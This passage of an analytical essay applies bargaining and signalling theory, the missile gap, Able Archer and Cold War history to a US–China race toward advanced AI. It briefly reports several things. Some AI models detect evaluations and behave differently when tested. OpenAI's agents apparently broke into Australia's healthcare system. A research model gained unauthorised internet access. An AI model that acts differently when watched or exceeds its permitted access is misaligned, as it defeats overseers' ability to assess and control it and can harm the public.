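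The objection about targets is strong for air strikes but weaker for cyberattacks, which might disrupt a training run without destroying any buildings. Delaney also points out that computing power is still quite concentrated. History favours Mazarr here, since Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria each hit one main site, whereas many companies and sites contribute to American AI.

Deterrence can also work without a clear threshold. Delaney observes that Russian pilots don't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot them down, and are more careful as a result. But both sides can see a plane in the wrong airspace, and its pilot can turn around. A government deciding whether a rival's latest model goes too far would have much less information.

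Mazarr's deeper disagreement is about how AI will develop. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, over a longer period and unevenly across fields, so that no country gains complete dominance in a single moment. If he is right, the case resembles the version of the worked example in which power shifts over eight years, giving the two countries time to adjust. Rendall and colleagues take faster development more seriously. They argue that AI coding agents already play a crucial part in building new AI systems, and that this may be an early stage of an intelligence explosion.

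### Riding out an attack

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) have since proposed a different use of Cold War experience. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. Their aim is to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course AI takes, and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

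The name recalls the Cold War idea that leaders had less reason to fire early if their missiles could "ride out" a nuclear attack. For AI, resilience could mean backup data centres, protected power supplies and spare computing capacity in several places.

Both strategies borrow from the Cold War, but they keep different parts of it.

| Feature of Cold War deterrence | Mutual assured AI malfunction | Rideout |
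|---|---|---|
| Each side can do the other great harm | Keeps this, and extends it to AI projects | Leaves nuclear deterrence in place, but makes AI harder to damage |
| Each side can survive an attack and respond | Gives this up for AI, since projects must remain vulnerable | Keeps this, and extends it to AI |
| Punishment follows an attack | Changes this, since a rival's progress is enough to provoke sabotage | Keeps this |

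Mazarr says that mutual assured AI malfunction reverses the logic of the Cold War. In his account, peace between the superpowers depended on neither being able to gain by striking first, while this strategy makes striking first the normal way to enforce the rules. He is right about the difference, but the Cold War followed that logic less closely than he suggests. Both superpowers built weapons that could destroy the other's missiles, as he acknowledges, and the Soviet Union considered attacking China in 1969. His alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, resembles Rideout but adds formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes.

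In Burdette and Demelash's framework, Rideout makes preventive attacks less effective and is meant to limit the military effects of a rival's lead. Mutual assured AI malfunction is meant to stop the power shift before it happens. Rideout seems safer if AI develops gradually, because it doesn't require anyone to attack on doubtful evidence. But if one country could gain a decisive lead within months, resilience at home would do less to reassure the country left behind.

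Rideout could also create a dangerous period while the protection is being built. Israel bombed the Osiraq reactor before it began operating, partly because an attack would have been harder to justify once the reactor contained radioactive fuel. If China saw the United States moving its most important computers into hardened sites, it might conclude that any sabotage had to happen soon. Mueller thinks most protective measures pose little threat to a rival, which is true of a backup power supply but less true of a shelter for the project that the rival fears most.

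## Comparing what each side knows about the other

Two states can go to war even when neither expects the balance of power to change, because they disagree about what it is now. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) treats this as the other main reason states fail to find a deal that both would prefer to fighting. A state has *private information* when it knows something about its own strength or resolve that its rival does not. It also has a reason to mislead its rival, since looking strong can help it demand better terms.

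### How disagreement can cause a war

Suppose two states are bargaining over a prize worth 100. The first thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war, but its rival puts that chance at 40 per cent and its own at 60 per cent. If each side would lose 10 in the fighting, whoever wins, the first state expects 70 − 10 = 60 from war and the rival expects 60 − 10 = 50. Neither will accept less than it expects from war, and the two amounts add up to 110, so no division of the prize would satisfy both.

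| Cost of war to each side | First state demands at least | Rival concedes at most | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 50 | None |
| 15 | 55 | 55 | Exactly one |
| 20 | 50 | 60 | Any share from 50 to 60 |

A deal exists only if the gap between the two estimates, here 30 points, is no larger than the two sides' costs added together.

The first state could try to close the gap by explaining why it is strong, but a weak state would say the same thing. Proving its strength might destroy the advantage. If a state shows its rival the flaw it would use to break into the rival's military networks, the rival will fix it.

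War can break out even when both governments reason well. Suppose a state and its rival are bargaining over something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. The rival knows that the state's chance of winning is either 70 per cent or 40 per cent, and considers the two equally likely. If the rival offers 60, the state will accept in either case, and the rival keeps 40. If the rival offers 30, a weak state will accept, and the rival keeps 70. A strong state will fight, and the rival can expect 30 − 10 = 20. The low offer is worth 45 on average, which is better than 40, so a sensible government would accept a 50 per cent risk of war. If each side would lose 20 by fighting, the safe offer would be better.

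*War Is in the Error Term*, a 1999 article by the political scientist Erik Gartzke, concludes from this kind of reasoning that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. If so, explaining why a particular crisis led to war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Two crises could involve the same uncertainty and end differently, so an analyst should be careful about crediting better leadership for the peaceful outcome.

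The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's causes to a race for superintelligence and considers private information the less important one. But the two causes interact. Better information about each other would help two states that disagree about who is stronger today, but it could also encourage a preventive attack if it showed that one of them was about to pull ahead.

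### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile, and it soon launched the first satellites. American officials began to worry that a surprise attack could destroy most of their bombers on the ground. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter 1975), a CIA history, records the intelligence agencies' estimates of how many launchers the Soviets would have. The Air Force dissented from each estimate.

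| Date of estimate | Launchers in 1961 | Launchers in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960, main estimate | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| June 1961, main estimate | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| June 1961, Air Force | At least 120 | 550 |
| September 1961, main estimate | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| September 1961, Air Force | About 50 | About 250 |
| Actual number | 4 | 91 |

The analysts went wrong by relying on their strongest evidence, that the Soviet Union kept testing its first ICBM, the SS-6. They were right that the missile worked. But it was huge, and its fuel could not stay in the tanks for long, so Moscow had decided to deploy only a few and wait for a better model.

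There were reasons for doubt at the time. In November 1958 a panel of experts expected to see 20 to 30 more tests by the following July, but by August there had been only 15. In April 1960 a working group finished examining about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range. CIA analysts estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles might require up to 500,000 construction workers, but nobody had seen any sign of them. The Air Force replied that American spy planes had not yet photographed much of the Soviet Union. This was true, but by that reasoning no failed search could count against the Air Force's theory, because the missiles could always be somewhere not yet photographed.

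A U-2 spy plane might have settled whether the missile gap was real in May 1960. Its route included Plesetsk and Yur'ya, where the Soviet Union was building launch sites, but Soviet forces shot it down before it reached either site. That August, an American satellite returned the first usable photographs of the country from space. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported in May 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax.

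By September the agencies had identified five confirmed or possible ICBM sites, according to the estimate reproduced in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). They had not suspected two of these before, so their earlier list had missed some sites and wrongly included others. But they now knew what a site looked like and roughly how long it took to build. They forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the actual number was 91.

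#### Who gained from the error

The Air Force stood to gain from high estimates of Soviet missile numbers because they justified buying more American missiles and bombers. In the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the journalist Fred Kaplan says that CIA analysts, by contrast, had nothing to gain from low estimates and found them hard to accept. Nearly everyone in American intelligence believed that Moscow wanted to be able to destroy US forces in a first strike. A few dozen missiles could not do that, so the analysts had to question their view of Soviet aims as well as their count.

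Democrats gained too, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. Day's *Of myths and missiles* rejects the common story that nobody told Kennedy the truth until he became president. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* reports a finding that he chose to believe the Air Force's numbers over the Eisenhower administration's, but cautions that his motives and the Air Force's are hard to establish. In office, Kennedy joked on tape that he was one of the patriotic and misguided people who had spread the myth.

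Khrushchev also gained for a while. He boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that the important thing was for Americans to believe in Soviet power. The historian Tim Naftali said at the JFK Library that Khrushchev bluffed because he knew he was behind and feared that the United States would take advantage. The Soviet air force had used a simpler trick at a 1955 air show, flying the same bombers past foreign observers repeatedly. Khrushchev also had a spy with access to the American estimates, so he could find out whether his bluff was working.

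The bargaining example helps explain why a bluff like this can be tempting. Suppose the United States has a 60 per cent chance of winning but thinks it is 40 per cent, while Moscow knows the truth. If each side would lose 10 by fighting, Washington will settle for 30, even though Moscow would concede as much as 70. Overestimating the other side makes a deal easier to find but worse for the side that is fooled. War becomes more likely if Washington discovers the truth and Moscow doesn't realise it, because Washington will then refuse demands that Moscow still expects it to accept.

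In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that earlier figures were estimates of what the Soviet Union could build, whereas the new ones were estimates of what it probably would build. Analysts could easily repeat the mistake of treating what a rival could build as what it will build, but they could just as well underestimate the rival. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) found that after the missile gap, which lasted about three years, the United States underestimated Soviet deployments for far longer. An analyst who learned from 1961 always to cut alarming estimates would have been wrong for most of the next decade.

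### RYAN and Able Archer

Soviet leaders also had trouble judging American intentions. In the early 1980s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, told its officers abroad to look for signs that NATO was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The programme was called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack.

The Soviet Union had a computer model that compared its power with that of the United States. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* reports that the model fixed American strength at 100 and gave Soviet strength as a percentage of it.

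| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin |
| 60 | Enough to prevent an American first strike |
| Below 40 | Dangerously inferior |

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret American review, says the model was supposed to warn Moscow when its position had become so weak that a pre-emptive attack might be justified. The model's score depends on the estimates entered into it. If Soviet strength is half of America's, the score should be 50, but if analysts overestimate American strength by a quarter, it will be 40 (50 divided by 125). American analysts made a much larger error during the missile gap, when the lowest figure in their main forecast of Soviet missiles for mid-1961 was 35 times too high.

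In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which commanders practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. In its fictional scenario, Soviet forces invaded West Germany with chemical weapons, and NATO eventually responded with nuclear strikes on cities in Eastern Europe. The advisory board reports that the Soviet Union put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert, and took other steps that American intelligence had previously seen only in real crises. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* describes how the American Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots learned of the alert and chose not to respond. The board thought he and his colleagues acted correctly but on instinct, because nobody had told them that Soviet leaders might be afraid.

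#### How close it came to war

Many historians, such as John Lewis Gaddis and Nate Jones, treat Able Archer as a near miss. Others, including Mark Kramer, Vojtech Mastny and Gordon Barrass, doubt that Soviet leaders ever thought the exercise was cover for an attack. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), Simon Miles uses archives from the former Soviet bloc to support the doubters. He finds that RYAN was still a research project in 1983 and remained far from operational for years. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, who led the KGB and later the Soviet Union, told the head of East German intelligence that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war".

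The two sides are partly answering different questions. There is good evidence that Soviet leaders feared American nuclear superiority. A 1995 study, presented in Burr and Savranskaya (2009), *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, found that American analysts had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated Moscow's fear of a first strike. It is also well established that some Soviet forces went on alert during the exercise. But neither fact shows that anyone in the Kremlin considered attacking first.

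The claim that RYAN's computer model raised the alarm in November 1983 fails the hoop test described earlier, because Miles shows that the model wasn't working by then. This doesn't show that there was no alert, since it could have had other causes. The board had American and British intelligence and the testimony of Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who defected to Britain, but not the archives that Miles later used. Miles has better evidence of what Soviet leaders were thinking.

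The board's advice about uncertainty is sounder than its view of the crisis. In 1984 American analysts had twice dismissed the Soviet alarm as propaganda. The board wanted them to estimate how likely each explanation was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Suppose there was a 20 per cent chance that the fear was real, that ignoring a real fear would do 100 units of harm, and that taking propaganda seriously would do 5. The expected harm would then be 20 from ignoring the alarm and 4 from taking it seriously. Making the exercise less alarming would therefore have been sensible even if Miles is right that nobody in Moscow was close to attacking.

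### What a rival can see of AI

Missiles are hard to find but easy to count once found. Large AI data centres are easier to find than missiles. Outside research groups such as Epoch AI already use satellite images and public records to estimate how much power the biggest ones have. A foreign government with spy satellites can presumably do at least as well.

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage gives three reasons why this information isn't enough. A country may control computers that are in another country, the same computers can do many different things, and better algorithms can get more out of the same hardware.

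Suppose an analyst knows the exact size of a rival's data centres, but knows only that the armed forces use between 5 and 50 per cent of them and that the rival's algorithms are one to three times as efficient as those of the analyst's country. The largest possible military effort is then 30 times the smallest. These figures are invented. By comparison, the American estimate of September 1961 ranged from 10 to 25 launchers, a factor of 2.5. The data centres still set an upper limit, because a chip can carry out only so many calculations per second. But an upper limit shows what a rival could do, and the same kind of figure led to the missile gap.

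A rival also can't judge a country's AI by the models on sale, because leading companies keep stronger ones unreleased. Even someone with access to a model might misjudge it, because models can often detect when they are being tested and may then behave differently than they would in real use. Some have written during a safety evaluation that the situation looked like a test. American instruments that tracked Soviet test flights didn't have this problem, because a missile can't change its behaviour in response to being watched.

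AI also makes the idea of private information harder to apply, because the idea assumes that each side at least knows its own strength. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI could honestly have denied that its agents had broken into Australia's healthcare system, because it didn't yet know that they had. In a crisis between the United States and China, either government might bluff without knowing it, or give a sincere assurance that turns out to be false.

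Bluffing is easier too. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that a country could fake an advance in AI and lead others to spend heavily trying to copy something impossible. The article adds that many of the scientists who worked on the atomic bomb feared a German one, although Hitler decided in June 1942 against an all-out effort to build it. Their fear was reasonable given what they knew, but Germany wasn't racing them, and the Soviet Union later stole the results of their work.

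### Why there may be no decisive moment

In 1949 the United States and Britain discovered that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb when their weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters. Some officials in Washington were still reluctant to believe it and needed more evidence. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, doubts that the arrival of superintelligence would be even that clear. Governments might only gradually realise that it existed, and might not notice when AI systems began to improve themselves.

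A nuclear test reveals a weapon, and the country that carries it out knows that its rivals can detect it, so both sides revise their estimates in the same direction at about the same time. By contrast, if a laboratory's AI becomes much better at finding submarines over six months, its own government may raise its estimate of its chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent while the rival's estimate of that chance stays at 50. Their disagreement would then have grown by 20 points without any event that either side could point to in negotiations.

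Uncertainty can also encourage restraint. The Modern War Institute suggests that governments may be less willing to strike first if they can't tell how well the attack would work. This is plausible for a planned attack, since a government that is unsure where a rival's submarines are has good reason to wait. Uncertainty is less likely to restrain a government that thinks its own submarines might be vulnerable and that waiting to find out is too dangerous.

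### Would faster progress be safer?

In her chapter, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when nobody knows how close anyone is. She defines AGI as a system that can reason, learn and plan by itself across many fields. She compares the pre-AGI period with 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty about nuclear weapons contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster progress could shorten the pre-AGI period, provided that governments and companies can see one another's test results and the size of one another's computing facilities.

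Kreps also thinks AGI could help governments understand one another. It might predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or what sanctions would do to the rival's economy. Countries would build their own systems but agree on common methods, so that their forecasts started from similar assumptions. RYAN was also meant to help a government judge a rival by computer, but it was secret and its builders already feared the worst. A shared method would partly guard against both problems. But each government would still decide what secret information to put in, and a model that made a suspicious government feel more certain of its suspicions could be worse than no model.

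Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger. Companies that used to hold back new models for months now often allow outside testers only days or weeks, and he attributes part of this to competition. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. He expects the same pressures to affect armed forces. One result could be a "flash war", in which military systems on each side react to the other's moves before any human can stop them. The term comes from the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading drove down share prices within minutes.

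He also doubts that governments would have time to adapt. During the Cold War, deterrence became reasonably stable through years of diplomacy and military contacts, whereas the leading AI company can change within months. A government that expects a rival to make its own nuclear weapons useless in a few months has little time to check whether it is right.

The missile gap supports half of Kreps's argument, because the uncertainty was dangerous and expensive and lasted about four years. But satellites and a spy ended it. Faster Soviet missile production would not have helped, and might have confirmed the Air Force's fears. In her proposal, ambiguity falls because countries are open about their progress, and they could be open about slow progress too. Kreps recognises that openness is hard to get, because a country that reveals its progress while its rival hides may lose out. A faster race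 makes that problem worse by raising the value of a short lead.

Kreps, writing in 2025, expected AGI in 15 to 30 years, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. AI has since advanced quickly enough that Brundage's forecast is the safer one to plan for. If he is right, the ambiguous period will be short whatever governments decide, and they have more to gain from making progress visible than from speeding it up.

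### Telling military AI from civilian AI

Even if a state knew everything a rival's AI could do, it would not know what the AI was for. In another chapter, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military forms look almost identical, so inspectors would have to examine it closely to check an agreement. It is also used so widely in the economy and armed forces that doing so would expose other secrets. Nuclear inspections avoided the second problem, because a visit to a power station reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

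One of their examples is a cargo ship that uses AI to navigate. A warship usually needs quarters for a large crew, which helps observers recognise it. A navy could put missile launchers on the automated cargo ship without changing its appearance much. A rival that knows this may have to treat every such ship as a possible warship. Similarly, an army could use drones built for monitoring crops to look for enemy soldiers.

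Governments can sometimes make military and civilian technology easier to tell apart. In the 1960s, military missiles and the rockets that launched satellites stood on similar pads. By the 1970s, the superpowers had moved many missiles into underground silos to protect them, while space agencies kept their rockets above ground, where they could be built to carry heavier loads. Vaynman and Volpe propose a similar separation for AI, in which a "cartel" of leading states and companies would agree to give military systems distinct hardware, verifiable watermarks or special safety procedures. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to profitable markets.

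The comparison with missiles also reveals a weakness in the proposal. The superpowers built silos to protect their missiles, and the clearer distinction was a side effect. A watermark would not make a military AI system work better, and might help an enemy find it. A country could also mark some of its systems and hide the rest. The proposal seems most promising where the marker is also militarily useful, as with special hardware that makes a weapon harder for outsiders to tamper with.

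### What Ukraine reveals

Wars between other countries are another source of information. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* argues that they are testing grounds where armed forces demonstrate AI and then pass on what they learn. According to the paper, China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge. The most valuable lessons may concern how to use a weapon, since people learn in combat how to get round an enemy's defences and fit new equipment into their tactics. Ukrainian counterintelligence has investigated reports that people linked to drug cartels joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones. The paper notes that human skill, rather than knowledge of AI, has spread to such groups so far.

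Washington and Beijing can correct some mistaken beliefs by watching the war in Ukraine. If a drone's software regularly finds targets after jamming has cut its radio link, a government can no longer assume that jamming will stop the drone. A laboratory demonstration would be less convincing, because the side giving it chooses the conditions. For some weapons, combat therefore gives both rivals evidence that neither controls, as satellites did for missile sites.

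The evidence is weaker than it looks. Armed forces publish videos of successful strikes but seldom of failures, so the videos don't show how often the software works. According to the Modern War Institute, both armies also use large numbers of decoys that imitate the appearance, heat and radar signature of real equipment. A rival watching from abroad may conclude that AI is bad at recognising tanks when in fact one side has good decoys. Software also changes much faster than missiles did, so a weakness that an observer notices may be gone two months later.

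The biggest gap in the evidence from Ukraine is that the United States and China are not fighting each other there. American analysts can study Russian and Ukrainian drones over farmland, but not China's best systems in a naval battle around Taiwan. Both countries also have good reason to keep their most valuable cyber tools out of someone else's war. If each decides that the fighting in Ukraine favours its own way of using AI, both could become more confident and disagree more about how a war between them would go, as in the bargaining example where one side's estimate is 70 per cent and the other's is 40.

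## Comparing how rivals signal resolve and restraint

Washington and Beijing can each try to show the other how much they care about a dispute, or that they have no plan to attack. Simply saying so is rarely convincing, because a government that cared much less, or was planning an attack, could say the same thing.

Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* concludes that even cheap talk, such as a threat backed only by words, can be informative. A threat can make the other side more hostile, so a government that cares little about an issue has a reason not to make one. But some governments that care a great deal also keep quiet, and war can follow because the rival never learned how serious they were.

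### How a costly signal works

Suppose a rival will give up a disputed stake only if it believes the other state cares enough about that stake. The state can try to prove that it does by spending resources it can't recover, for instance on moving troops. The table shows what the state gains if it convinces the rival.

| Payment | Gain if the stake is worth 10 | Gain if the stake is worth 4 | What the rival learns from the payment |
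|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | Nothing, since both kinds of state would make the claim |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | Nothing, since both would pay |
| 5 | 5 | −1 | The stake is worth 10 to this state |
| 11 | −1 | −7 | Neither kind of state would pay this |

If one state values the stake at 10 and another values it at 4, only the first will accept a loss of 5 to show how much it values the stake. Any loss between 4 and 10 separates the two states in the same way.

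The rival also has to see the payment. If the state spends its 5 in secret, the rival learns nothing and the money is wasted. A signal that the rival will probably miss isn't worth sending either. If the rival has a 40 per cent chance of noticing, even the state that cares most can expect only 0.4 × 10 = 4 in return for its 5, so it won't pay.

### Sunk costs and tied hands

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways of making a signal costly. A state *sinks costs* when it pays at once and can't recover the money whatever happens later, as in the table. It *ties its hands* when it arranges to suffer later if it fails to do what it said. Leaders often do this by making a public promise that voters would punish them for breaking. Political scientists call this punishment an *audience cost*.

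Suppose the state is sure to win a war over the stake, but would lose 6 by fighting. If it values the stake at 10, fighting is worth 4. If it values the stake at 4, fighting is worth −2, so it would rather back down and get nothing. But if its leader has publicly promised to fight and would lose 3 by breaking the promise, fighting becomes the smaller loss. The state will now carry out its threat if the rival doesn't give way, even though the war wasn't worth fighting before the leader spoke.

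Fearon finds that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying their hands makes war more likely. Leaders never bluff in his model, but he acknowledges that some real leaders do and leaves open why.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more kinds of cost. *Installment costs* are paid in the future whatever the state does, like the upkeep of a foreign base. *Reducible costs* are paid in advance, but the state gets some of the value back if it carries out its threat. A bomb shelter is expensive in peacetime but saves lives in a war, so a government that builds one would lose less by fighting.

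Quek tested all four on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each person read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory, and that the signal carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out its threat.

| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
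| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

People found a slightly costly threat more convincing than a free one for only one of the four kinds of cost, the kind the state could get back by fighting. This fits the worked example, in which a payment of 3 does not prove resolve.

The comparison between the rows is less reliable. A cost of zero is the same under any description, yet the average rating for a threat with no cost ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording alone therefore moved the average by as much as 1.34 points, more than a high cost did for any kind except reducible costs. The participants were also judging imaginary countries and were shown the exact cost, which no government knows.

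### One visible signal and one concealed one

The political scientist Robert Jervis thought the American blockade of Cuba in 1962 could have been a bluff and offered no strong proof of resolve. Quek replies that it involved several kinds of cost at once. Kennedy's advisers expected the ships to stay for some time, perhaps months, and Kennedy warned the public of the sacrifice. He also evacuated the families of American personnel from Guantanamo Bay on the day he announced the blockade, which would have reduced American losses in a war.

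Some of the most persuasive evidence of American resolve may have been less conspicuous than warships. Just before Khrushchev wrote his conciliatory letter of 26 October, Soviet military intelligence told him that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Setting aside hospital beds costs far less than running a naval patrol, but it is useful mainly to a government that expects to fight.

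Khrushchev knew about Kennedy's promise to remove the missiles from Turkey, but American voters and most of NATO did not. The secrecy spared Kennedy political damage at home. According to the encyclopedia article *Audience cost*, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo argues that secret agreements can bring lasting peace when a leader's public would oppose the terms. But secrecy meant that voters could not punish Kennedy if he broke his word.

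Kennedy's secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey was still worth something, because Khrushchev could check within months whether they had gone and could have embarrassed Kennedy by revealing the deal if they hadn't. A secret promise to stop training AI for cyberattacks would be much harder to check. The missiles stood at known sites, but a government could continue the training in a building that looked the same from above whether or not it was keeping the promise.

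### Threats that leave something to chance

Sinking costs works badly for nuclear threats, since nothing a government could spend would prove that it is willing to commit suicide. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed that a leader could raise the risk of a nuclear war starting by accident or against orders, rather than threaten to start one deliberately. For example, the leader could let junior commanders fire without permission. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance".

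Suppose each side would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. A state that values the stake at 10 would accept a risk of war of up to 1 per cent, because 1 per cent of 1,000 is 10. A state that values it at 4 would accept at most 0.4 per cent. The first state can therefore prove that it values the stake more than the second by creating a risk of 0.5 per cent, just as it could by giving up 5. The expected loss is 5 either way, but giving up 5 is a certain and limited loss, while running the risk in 200 crises would lead to one nuclear war on average.

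#### Would automation make a threat more believable?

*Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) includes computers able to start wars among the ways a state can tie its hands. A person may lose the nerve to carry out a threat, but a computer, Reiter writes, "is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

The Soviet Union built a partly automated system for nuclear retaliation, known as Dead Hand. Once switched on, it monitored for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected them and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued in War on the Rocks that the United States needs a Dead Hand too. The Soviet system may have made retaliation more certain, but Moscow kept it secret during the Cold War, so it could not have worked as a signal to Washington.

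In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more effective. They asked British people to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacked his forces there with missiles or aircraft. In one version Putin kept control of the decision, while in the other AI would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's orders.

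The researchers ran the experiment three times. In the second, they removed a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision, because that sentence might have exaggerated the effect. In the third, 117 members of Parliament each read both versions, in random order. The table shows the effect of automating the threat.

| Outcome | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
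|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Up 12.3 percentage points | Up | No clear change, about 39% in both versions |
| Support for attacking despite the threat | Down; strong opposition rose from 10.9% to 20% | No clear change | Down about 9 points |
| Expected chance of an accidental launch | Up more than 13 points | Up | No clear change |

According to the theory, automating a threat makes people believe it, and that belief makes them back down. The public's responses mostly fit the first half of this theory. The MPs became less willing to fight but did not think nuclear war was any more likely, so their reluctance must have had another cause. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs felt less sure of their estimate of that risk when a machine was in charge, or thought that an automated threat would give them a better excuse for retreating. MPs who saw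 both versions may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for, although earlier work suggests that showing participants both versions is generally sound.

The experiment also assumes that the rival believes the signal, which is the hardest part to achieve. Participants knew from their own intelligence agencies that Russia had switched the system on. In a real crisis, NATO would have to verify what a piece of software was set to do, and Putin would have a strong reason to claim that he had given up control while secretly keeping a way to cancel the launch. The results are good evidence that a claim of automation can frighten people who believe it, but they don't show whether a government could convince its rival that the claim is true.

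### Signals available in AI rivalry

One side learns more from the other's act if it can see the act, if a state with different intentions would have to give up too much to do the same, and if the act is hard to undo. In AI, it also matters who acts, because private companies do much of the work.

| Signal | Can the rival see it? | Is it costly? | Is it easy to reverse? | Does it come from the government? |
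|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying AI weapons | The machines, but not what their software can do | Yes, though the weapons are useful anyway | Moving them takes time; changing their software doesn't | Yes |
| Public commitment | Yes | Only if someone would punish a breach | A statement is; a law is harder to change | Yes, if officials or legislators make it |
| Limit on computing power | Partly, since large data centres are visible but their use is not | Yes | Depends on whether the chips are switched off, destroyed or held abroad | Only if the state imposes it |
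| Pause in training | Hardly | More so the longer it lasts | Yes | Usually not |
| Inspection | Yes | Yes, since it can expose secrets | Visits can stop, but the rival keeps what it learned | Yes, though companies must open their doors |

AI could make military deployments less convincing. States have long committed themselves to defending an ally by stationing a few soldiers in its territory, because those soldiers' deaths would make it hard to stay out of a war. If the United States sent uncrewed boats towards Taiwan instead, China could sink them without killing anyone. Beijing would also know that Washington could send or abandon the boats more easily than it could soldiers.

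The best-known public commitments concern nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* reports that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in late 2024 not to give AI authority over nuclear weapons, and that an American defence law for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop. A government that never wanted to automate gives up little by making either commitment, and a secret breach would be hard to detect. The law is the stronger signal because Congress would have to change it in public.

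A rival would learn the most from inspection, but inspectors would need to show both that the AI systems they know about can't do what the rival fears and that there are no others. A visit to one data centre might show the first, while showing the second could require tracking most of a country's advanced chips. Vaynman and Volpe's worry about exposing other military secrets applies fully here.

#### The pauses of autumn 2026

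In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment.

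Neither pause would give Beijing much evidence of restraint. Outsiders knew about them chiefly because the companies said so. Both were short, and Anthropic's smaller experiments continued. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* estimated in December that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. OpenAI had also lost control of a model, which might lead even a company determined to win the race to pause.

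Both pauses were decisions by companies rather than signals from a state, and neither company could promise that a competitor or the Pentagon would slow down too. But a foreign government might not make this distinction. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to research quoted in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026). If they saw a pause the same way, they could mistake it for a change in American policy and feel deceived when another company carried on.

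Rivals could also dismiss a call for restraint as a manoeuvre. In June Anthropic proposed a coordinated slowdown across the leading laboratories. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai presented this as part of a broader company strategy that included defence work, cybersecurity and political advocacy. Some Americans were suspicious too. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he doesn't think the proposal was a genuine call to slow down.

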